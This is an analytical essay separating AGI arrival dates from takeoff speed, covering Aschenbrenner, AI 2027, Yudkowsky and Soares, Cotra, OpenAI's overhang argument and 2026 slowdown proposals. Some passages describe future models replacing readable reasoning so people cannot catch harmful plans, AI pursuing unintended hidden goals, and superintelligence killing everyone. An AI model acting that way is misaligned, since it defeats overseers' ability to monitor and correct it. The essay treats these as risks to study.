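Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked on aligning superhuman AI at OpenAI, argues for an early arrival of AGI and a fast takeoff in separate chapters of *Situational Awareness*. According to a talk abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because computing power and algorithms have each been improving roughly threefold a year. He also expects developers to keep turning chatbots into more useful agents.

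The takeoff argument is in his next chapter, Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expects AI companies to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers and thinks that they could do a decade of work on algorithms in a year or less:

0.5 orders of magnitude a year × 10 years = 5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000

He then answers objections. Having more researchers doesn't provide more computing power for experiments, but he only claims that a million times more research effort would make progress ten times as fast. The last parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would delay the acceleration by perhaps two years. Good ideas may get harder to find, but he reads the evidence as favouring acceleration and thinks such a large increase in effort would overcome the problem for some time. Critics may find these answers too optimistic,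 especially the one about experiments, which he considers the most important bottleneck, but he states the speed claim clearly and defends it.

He is also fairly careful about what AGI means. He says the acceleration requires systems as good as the best researchers, not the 100 million junior software engineers he expects earlier. He allows that the models of 2026 or 2027 might be only early versions of these systems. In that case, he expects the tenfold acceleration to be delayed until 2028, with superintelligence by the end of the decade.

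Aschenbrenner's takeoff argument does depend on the date in one place. He gets his 100 million researchers by estimating how many chips companies will own in 2027. If AGI arrived in 2035 and companies had kept buying chips, the same calculation would give more researchers, and the initial burst of progress could be larger. A later arrival date wouldn't by itself make his takeoff slower.

His case for worrying about alignment depends on a fast takeoff. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, part of Situational Awareness, he explains that developers now align models by having people rate their behaviour, a method that fails once people can no longer understand what a model is doing. For example, nobody could reliably check a million lines of code in a language the AI had just invented. He thinks researchers can find a replacement, and writes that if progress stays iterative and developers insist on rigorous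 testing, "it should all be doable". But he fears that AI might go from human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, so that the first serious failure people see could already be a catastrophe.

This version of the "no time to iterate" argument includes the missing premise, which is that the transition lasts less than a year. Aschenbrenner infers the lack of time from that duration, not from the date when the transition begins.

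He also gives a reason to expect that lessons from early AGI won't carry over. Current models often reason in written English, which lets people catch them planning something harmful. He expects AI researchers to replace this with more efficient reasoning that people can't read. In a fast takeoff, that change and about a decade's worth of others would happen within months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, also treats date and speed as separate questions. It links to one forecast for timelines and another for takeoff. During 2027, AIs at a fictional American company go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. That was roughly the forecasters' median guess, but they thought it could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower:

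five times faster: 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months  
five times slower: 12 × 5 = 60 months, or 5 years

The slow end of this range isn't a fast takeoff in the usual sense. Someone could accept the scenario's opening date and still expect five years between an AI that does most of an engineer's job and one that surpasses everyone.

The forecasters also distinguish how quickly AI progresses from how far it can go. They measure automation by how much faster algorithms improve than they would without AI. If people would have hit hard limits after five to ten more years of research, AI that made research 100 times as fast would hit the same limits in about 18 to 37 days, and progress would then stop. A forecaster who predicts superintelligence therefore needs to argue both that research will be fast and that the limits are far enough away.

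A story has to choose one date and one speed, and the title of AI 2027 mentions only the date. Readers can easily miss that only some of the dangers in the story depend on that date. The Chinese government is behind but close enough to steal the leading model, which depends on who is ahead in 2027. But the company's inability to check what goals its AI has learned could occur at any date and any speed.

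### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the hardest of these texts to classify, because critics and authors disagree about what it assumes. Its title states a conditional with no date in it. A short version of the argument might be:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will pursue goals that nobody intended.
2. It will be able to kill everyone, and its goals will give it reason to.
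3. What developers learn from weaker systems won't be enough to prevent this.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

The date matters only because the conclusion is limited to superintelligence built with "methods like today's". If superintelligence took until 2080, developers might build it quite differently, and the conclusion wouldn't cover that case. A short timeline makes it more likely that they would use methods like today's. Someone arguing that governments must act this year also needs a claim about when superintelligence could arrive, or about how long governments take to act.

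Takeoff speed matters to the third step. When Yudkowsky and Collier disagree about whether the book needs a fast takeoff, they are partly arguing about different conclusions. The book can show that superintelligence would be dangerous without assuming anything about speed, but to show that disaster is almost certain, it has to rule out the possibility that years of experience with nearly superhuman AI would teach developers what they need to know. Either a fast takeoff or a good argument that the experience wouldn't help would rule that out.

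The book's fictional scenario makes the dispute harder to settle because its events unfold very quickly, even though speed is not one of the book's stated premises. Rejecting the story as implausibly fast doesn't answer the argument, and readers who find the story convincing may have accepted a fast takeoff without noticing.

### The same mistakes among sceptics

Sceptics can also use a claim about the date to answer a claim about speed:

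1. Forecasters expected AGI in 2027 and now expect it in 2032.
2. So they were wrong about fast takeoff.

To make this argument valid, a sceptic has to add that whatever delays AGI will also slow progress after it arrives. That is plausible if AGI turns out to be harder to build, but less so if the delay comes from a chip shortage that then ends.

Past forecasts show how separate the two claims are. Chalmers lists several, including Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity, or intelligence explosion, by 2021. Neither prediction came true. This is a good reason to distrust the methods behind them, such as extrapolating from computer hardware, which Yudkowsky later disowned. It's also some reason to be cautious about the people who used those methods. But Good's argument that machines could design better machines doesn't include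 a date, so critics need a different objection to it, such as diminishing returns.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar conditional claim, that AI able to substitute for human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. This claim doesn't depend on whether such AI exists by 2030. Evidence that cleverer researchers can't speed up most experiments would count against it.

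Critics of Aschenbrenner illustrate the difference. *AI Timelines and National Security: The Obstacles to AGI by 2027* (Kannegieter, 2024) challenges his claim that AGI is imminent. If those obstacles are real, AGI will arrive later, but the year after it arrives could be just as dangerous as Aschenbrenner fears. Lee (2024) goes further in the subtitle of *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, where he says he doesn't expect an intelligence explosion "this decade—or maybe ever". A later arrival date would be enough to rule out an explosion this decade, but to rule one out forever, he would have to show either that AGI will never arrive or that it won't set off an explosion when it does.

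Another sceptical argument starts from the economy:

1. Businesses are adopting AI slowly.
2. So AI's abilities will improve slowly.

The missing premise is that AI improves only as fast as businesses adopt it. Adoption does help AI improve, because AI companies need customers to pay for research and can learn from how people use their products. But a company can use a new model in its own laboratory long before a hospital approves it. As Aschenbrenner writes, "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research". Slow adoption is mainly evidence about what Davidson calls impact takeoff. He notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that impact takeoff depends much more on deployment decisions than capability takeoff does.

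The best-known sceptical case of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, and say that each happens at its own pace. Slow adoption is only part of their argument against superintelligence, although people sometimes cite the essay as if it were the whole argument.

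To support their doubts about takeoff, they also argue that AI has to learn many skills from real-world experience, which takes time and is sometimes dangerous. They add that even a very intelligent machine couldn't do much better than trained people with good tools at tasks such as forecasting world events or persuading people. If that is right, AI could surpass human intelligence by some measures without gaining the power to defeat humanity. Both claims are about what AI can do, so they would matter even if every company adopted AI tomorrow.

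AI Futures Project's reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), disputes both parts of the case. It argues that people are already adopting AI unusually quickly, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to expect strict limits on how fast AI can improve. The second disagreement is more important for takeoff. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals and banks will take twenty years to reorganise around AI, the events of *AI 2027* could still begin inside one company that uses AI to do its own research. If they are right about the limits, their case against fast takeoff holds even if adoption is quick.

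### Do people disagree about risk because they disagree about takeoff?

A decade ago, Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence, people who argued about the danger from AI often argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century away. Now even many people who aren't very worried expect it within ten years, or within five, or think it has already arrived. Yet people still disagree about how much danger there is and what governments should do. Cotra thinks hidden disagreement about takeoff explains why.

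She thinks this is because many of the unworried expect little or no takeoff after AGI. Some think AGI will help keep economic growth at 2% a year for a while longer or raise it by half a percentage point. Others feel they are a few years from meeting "an unfathomably advanced alien species". Both groups can predict that AGI will arrive in 2028.

She shows how much follows from this one difference. If a country has a six-month lead in AI, the value of the lead depends on how many years of progress at the old human pace AI produces each year:

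no acceleration: 0.5 × 1 = half a year's lead in weapons technology  
ten times as fast: 0.5 × 10 = 5 years  
400 times as fast: 0.5 × 400 = 200 years

A technological lead of half a year is rarely decisive, but a lead of two centuries almost certainly would be. The case for slowing AI down also gets stronger the more AI speeds up progress. If progress is extremely fast, Cotra thinks it would be well worth having even a year or two to adjust to technology from 2100 before dealing with technology from 2200. If AI barely speeds up progress, there is much less to adjust to.

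The arguments between Aschenbrenner and Lee, and between AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor, fit her diagnosis fairly well. In both, the people who worry less also doubt that progress will accelerate sharply after AI reaches human level. It fits less well among people who expect a fast takeoff. Aschenbrenner thinks AGI could arrive by 2027 and superintelligence within a year after that, about as short and fast as any forecast here. But he writes "I am not a doomer", considers alignment solvable and thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. Takeoff speed can't explain this difference. Aschenbrenner disagrees with them about how hard alignment is and how much of what developers learn from weaker AI will still apply to superintelligence.

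Carlsmith is a different kind of exception because he finds a serious risk without assuming a fast takeoff. To reject his conclusion, someone who expected a slow takeoff would have to dispute something else, such as his claim that competition will push companies to deploy flawed systems. Cotra's explanation therefore accounts better for why many people feel little concern than for why concerned people differ. She presents it as a suspicion about many of the people who aren't particularly worried, so these exceptions limit its scope more than they refute it.

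Her description of the disagreement could also cause some of the confusion she wants to clear up. She writes that it is "secretly still mostly about timelines", meaning timelines to a transformed world. The date of that transformation depends on both when AGI arrives and how long takeoff lasts, so two people could disagree about it for either reason. And because she measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, two people who expect superintelligence within months of AGI could still expect takeoffs of very different lengths if one thinks factories and experiments will take decades to catch up.

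Cotra's diagnosis would be easy to test in conversation with two people who both expect AGI in 2028, one of whom puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 50%. Each would estimate the risk again, assuming that AI will produce a century of technological progress in the year after it arrives. If their new estimates are close, most of their disagreement was about takeoff. If the sceptic moves only from 2% to 5%, they should be arguing about alignment instead.

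## Could an earlier arrival be safer if it made takeoff slower?

In early 2023, OpenAI published its plan for developing AGI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, divided possible futures into four by whether timelines were short or long and whether takeoff was slow or fast. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with slow takeoff were "the safest quadrant in this two-by-two matrix".

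Altman thought shorter timelines would make it easier for developers to coordinate. He also thought they would make a slow takeoff more likely by leaving less of a "compute overhang", meaning unused computing power that could let AI improve suddenly. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt. OpenAI added in the same statement that AGI developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

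### The argument step by step

The forum post's two writers did not work at OpenAI, and neither fully accepted the claim. They tried to work out the best case for it:

1. A slow takeoff without large jumps is safer than a fast one.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI arrives early.
3. A year during takeoff is worth more for safety than a year before it.
4. So people may be safer if AGI arrives early, even though they have less time beforehand.

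They also had to assume that alignment isn't so hard that even a slow takeoff ends in disaster.

The writers concede that long timelines with slow takeoff would be safer still, since people would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. The argument works only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. These invented numbers show how that could happen:

| | Risk if takeoff is slow | Risk if takeoff is fast | Chance of slow takeoff | Overall risk |
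|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives early | 15% | 45% | 70% | 24% |
| AGI arrives late | 10% | 40% | 40% | 28% |

A late arrival is five percentage points safer at either takeoff speed, but an early arrival is safer overall because it makes a slow takeoff more likely. If the chance of a slow takeoff after a late arrival were above 53% instead of 40%, the late arrival would be safer overall.

Forecasters can still treat an early arrival as a sign of a fast takeoff, because both are likely if AGI is easy to build. OpenAI's claim matters for policy only if hurrying would itself slow takeoff when the difficulty of building AGI stays the same.

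An earlier arrival might make coordination easier, partly because there were only a few leading companies in 2023, all of them Western. Training an advanced model also took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it, which might not remain true. But the way developers bring AGI forward can undo this advantage. One reader of OpenAI's statement thought ChatGPT had shortened timelines and intensified the race between companies. If so, AGI would arrive while there were still few developers, but they would be less willing to slow down together.

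### Two meanings of "overhang"

People use "overhang" in two ways, and early arrival reduces only one kind.

In one sense, overhang is computing power that becomes available while nobody is using it to advance AI. Suppose AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, and the price of a given amount of computing power halved every two years. A training run that cost $10 billion at the start would cost far less at the end:

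$10 billion ÷ 2⁵ ≈ $310 million

A company that still had $10 billion could immediately do a training run 32 times as large. If it built AGI with the original amount of computing power, it could afford about 32 times as many copies. If research had continued, developers would have used each improvement as it came. Early arrival leaves less of this kind of overhang because chips have had less time to improve.

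In the other sense, overhang is how much more computing power developers could already be using if they tried as hard as possible. If a company built AGI in 2028 with a $10 billion training run but could have raised $300 billion, it could quickly do a run 30 times as large. If AGI arrived in 2045, after companies had spent all they could raise for years, they would have little room to increase spending. Early arrival therefore means more overhang in this sense, which would tend to make takeoff faster. A commenter made this objection in 2023, pointing out that companies were still spending far less than they could.

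A late arrival doesn't necessarily create overhang in the first sense, either. AGI might take ten years because it is hard to build, with developers working on it throughout and using new chips as they arrive. Or developers might stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Both are ten-year timelines, but unused computing power builds up only if developers stop. Altman's reason for preferring short timelines is therefore a much better objection to a temporary halt than to a long timeline that results from AGI being hard to build.

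Unused ideas can have the same effect as unused chips. In his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander explains that an AI somewhat smarter than people might find efficient algorithms that developers had missed and become vastly smarter on the chips it already has. If developers find most of those algorithms first, further progress requires more chips, which are slow to buy and hard to hide. How much smarter the AI could become this way depends on how many good algorithms are left when it arrives, which nobody knows.

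### Trading a year now for half a year later

Even if hurrying does slow takeoff, it also leaves less time before takeoff begins. In a 2023 online discussion, Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring AGI forward by about half a year. Progress also depends on investment, better chips, training new researchers and building products. More impressive AI speeds these up, but by less than a full year.

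Suppose AGI is ten years away, and people would spend six of those years with fairly weak systems and four with systems close to AGI. If developers speed up by a year now, people get five years with weak systems and four and a half with strong ones. AGI arrives after nine and a half years. If each later year is worth v present years for safety, the two paths are equally good when:

6 + 4v = 5 + 4.5v, so v = 2

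In Christiano's example, the gains and losses from hurrying are therefore equal if later years are worth twice as much as present ones. If later years are worth less, hurrying does more harm than good. The table shows the net gain or loss from hurrying, measured in present years, for different values of later years and amounts of time regained.

| Time regained for each year lost now | Later year worth 1 present year | Worth 2 | Worth 4 | Worth 10 |
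|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 6 months | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 9 months | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 |

The same calculation applies to a pause. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* guessed that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress. If so, a six-month pause in work on algorithms would still allow three months of the usual progress from hardware, so people would gain six months now and lose three later. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. The three lost months would then be worth thirty present months, far more than the six gained. If later time were worth only 1.5 times as much, the lost months would be worth four and a half, and the pause would be worthwhile.

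There are good reasons to value later time more. Researchers can experiment on more dangerous systems, governments often regulate only after they see a problem, and people learn to live with AI by using it. Alexander notes that someone studying the safety of industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about today's AI. But the advantage of later time is smaller for theoretical research that doesn't need advanced models. The alignment researchers he spoke to in 2023 said they already had plenty to study, and one thought the case for hurrying had made sense five years earlier but no longer did.

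How much time people regain is also uncertain. A researcher at AI Impacts described preliminary, unpublished work on past technologies, in which large advances didn't seem to slow later progress in percentage terms. If AI followed that pattern, a year's acceleration now would bring AGI forward by a full year, and people would regain nothing. This is weak evidence because the dataset was small and probably incomplete, but Christiano's estimate of half a year was also a guess.

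How much an earlier arrival would slow takeoff probably depends on what developers speed up. Christiano thought that avoiding an obvious technique, such as having a model reason in steps, was an especially poor way to slow AI, because someone would soon discover it and progress would catch up quickly. A delay in building chip factories would be harder to make up.

Christiano thought faster progress had probably changed from beneficial to harmful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If developers had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world might have had more time to respond to the danger and do useful research. By 2023, he thought, hurrying was probably harmful, though less harmful than people would expect if they ignored the time regained later. He thought he might eventually change his mind if really good safety work turned out to begin only with later systems.

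This makes the argument for hurrying temporary. As AI approaches the dangerous stage, a year now becomes almost as valuable as a year later, and less of the later period remains to be extended. In 2026 Amodei used similar reasoning to argue for slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the risks of weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very useful because he considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into alignment.

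### Can developers choose a slow takeoff?

A developer that hurries can be fairly confident of bringing AGI forward, but not of slowing takeoff. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* wrote that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, not on what companies choose. Even so, the commenter favoured hurrying after comparing two possible worlds:

| | Chance of survival if companies hurry | If they don't |
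|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
| Overhang matters and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |
| Average, if both worlds are equally likely | 25% | 3% |

With these numbers, companies should hurry unless they are about 98% sure that they are in the more dangerous world. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the guess that hurrying makes survival ten times as likely in the safer world. If hurrying raised the chance of survival there only from 5% to 5.5%, it would be the worse choice whenever the probability of being in the dangerous world was more than one third.

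OpenAI's investments also make the overhang argument harder to accept. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* (2025) reports that the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure with roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, and that Altman wanted to eventually add a gigawatt every week. When he earlier sought money for chip manufacturing, critics asked why someone worried about overhang would want more chips, and some suspected that he had made up the argument to justify what OpenAI already wanted to do.

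A defender could reply that chips create no overhang if developers use them as soon as they arrive, because capability would then rise along with the supply. This answers part of the objection, but once AGI existed, more chips would let its developers run more copies of it, which would probably make takeoff faster. Someone who mainly wanted a slow takeoff would therefore have reason to limit chip production. A commenter thought this might be easier than limiting software, because chip manufacturing depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, and a few participants could slow production for everyone.

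The argument also doesn't justify going as fast as possible. In the gradual approach Alexander describes, a company releases one system, waits until people have adapted to it and researchers have learned all they can from it, then releases the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Nobody thought people had fully adapted to one system before the next appeared.

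A better reason for a careful company to hurry is to build a lead, then use it to pause for safety work just before AI becomes dangerous, when a pause would teach it more than an earlier one. Alexander doubts that such leads last. Several companies matched OpenAI's language models within months, and he thinks OpenAI's research moved the whole field forward. The plan also requires companies to give up their lead when it is most valuable to them, and governments to respond sensibly. If any of them fail to, hurrying will have shortened the time before dangerous AI without providing the later pause that was meant to make up for it.

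In another 2023 discussion, one commenter tentatively ranked long timelines with a fast takeoff as the safest combination, because researchers would have longer to prepare and companies would have less time to compete. Someone replied that a slow takeoff provides warning shots, which could lead governments to reduce the pressure to rush. The commenter accepted that warning shots could help but didn't expect them to outweigh the extra years of competition.

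They did agree that it matters when developers slow down, because an extra year just before AI becomes dangerous is worth much more than an extra year spent with early chatbots. In 2023, another writer tentatively accepted OpenAI's view that short timelines and slow takeoff are the safest combination, but thought takeoff had already begun and so wanted to slow AI down.

### Proposals to slow development in 2026

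Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Evaluators could check whether companies are keeping to an agreed pace, though they don't slow AI down by themselves.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability". That could mean a later arrival or a longer takeoff, depending on how we define the start of takeoff. If takeoff begins at AGI and the critical level comes earlier, he is proposing to delay arrival. If takeoff begins when AI can do a fifth of people's cognitive work, as in Davidson's definition, much of the extra time could fall within takeoff, making it longer without delaying its start.

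In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he wants laws that slow development enough to make it safe. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) describes a proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work.

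According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares this waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that limits the reaction. It would have the greatest effect on the fastest takeoffs. Suppose six generations of models separate AGI from superintelligence, and each has to wait before helping with the next:

six-month takeoff: 6 months + 6 × (2 to 3 months) = 18 to 24 months  
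three-year takeoff: 36 months + 6 × (2 to 3 months) = 48 to 54 months

The rule would make the six-month takeoff three to four times as long, but the three-year takeoff only a third to a half longer. These are upper limits, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. The rule would also delay AGI if it took effect beforehand, perhaps by six to nine months if three generations remained. A company might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so the rule would need to count those steps together.

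Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making the next generation more capable. Over six generations, that would add at most 84 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which the model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. It says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready.

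The postponement is a one-time delay of at least six weeks, so by itself it does little to lengthen takeoff. Smaller research projects are continuing, which could let Anthropic make up some of the time. The postponement might not delay AGI if another company gets there first. According to Diario TI, it was not a response to a specific incident, unlike the pauses that followed the summer's incidents.

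OpenAI now also wants limits on AI progress, although it hasn't renounced its 2023 view. In September, Altman said he accepted that pacing would slow progress, but that it did not mean stopping. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. If safety cases take time to prepare, they could both delay AGI and lengthen takeoff, since developers would need one for each major advance.

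OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can become. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. It also proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Limits on superintelligence would lengthen takeoff or stop it partway, without necessarily delaying AGI. The thresholds could delay AGI if they come before it, or slow takeoff if they come after. Both proposals fit OpenAI's 2023 preference for reaching AGI early and then slowing down.

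Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI research could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He thinks AI will help with safety research too, but probably not enough to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree soon on a common limit that they won't cross until they can monitor AI better.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Withholding them would slow AI's effect on the economy but not its improvement inside companies, so people outside might see little change until a company released something far more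 powerful.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI. If the ban worked and did not cover AGI, takeoff would stop short of superintelligence no matter when AGI arrived.

| Proposal | Effect on AGI's arrival | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | None directly | None directly, but they could enforce other limits |
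| Anthropic's six-week postponement | Little or no delay | Probably none |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Delay, if the rule starts before AGI | Longer, especially if it would otherwise be fast |
| Capability thresholds | Delay, if some come before AGI | Longer, if some come after AGI |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Probably none | Longer, or stopped partway |
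| Withholding new capabilities from the public | Little or none | Slower effects on the economy, but not slower improvement |
| Ban on superintelligence | None, unless it also covers AGI | Stopped before superintelligence |

These effects depend on all the leading developers taking part. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back China. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) says Amodei would use restrictions on chip exports to stop China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. The restrictions could preserve the American lead, but might also make China less willing to coordinate.

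Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so if he still opposed it, that would be because he values AI's benefits and believes developers can build AI safely.

### Would slowing down now create an overhang?

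A slowdown could still produce the jump that OpenAI warned about in 2023. Suppose a law stopped companies from training more capable models for two years, while the number of chips doubled each year. When the ban ended, companies would have four times as many chips. If they could use them all at once, some of the extra time before AGI would come in exchange for a faster takeoff.

Limiting computing power as well would reduce this problem, but Amodei prefers to limit capability. Limits on computing power may not be enough, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using that power more efficiently, according to a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Developers could keep finding better algorithms during a freeze on chips, then use them all when it ended.

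Capability limits also have to be based on the right measure. Pachocki wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It reports that models below 0.8 have shown "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

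But a model can improve a lot without a lower perplexity. Mint's *Explained* (2026) includes Pachocki's own warning that the measure misses the large gains from having a model reason step by step. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. Developers could therefore keep making models more capable without crossing a limit on perplexity alone. Once they were allowed to improve pretraining as well, they could combine it with everything they had learned in the meantime, and capability might jump.

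The way a limit ends may therefore matter as much as how long it lasts. When a fixed two-year ban ended, companies could immediately use all their new chips and algorithms, whether or not safety research had caught up. With a series of thresholds, they would have to show adequate safeguards before each further increase, so even a large overhang need not produce a fast takeoff. This would work only if governments could still enforce the thresholds when companies had far more computing power and a much stronger reason to cross them.
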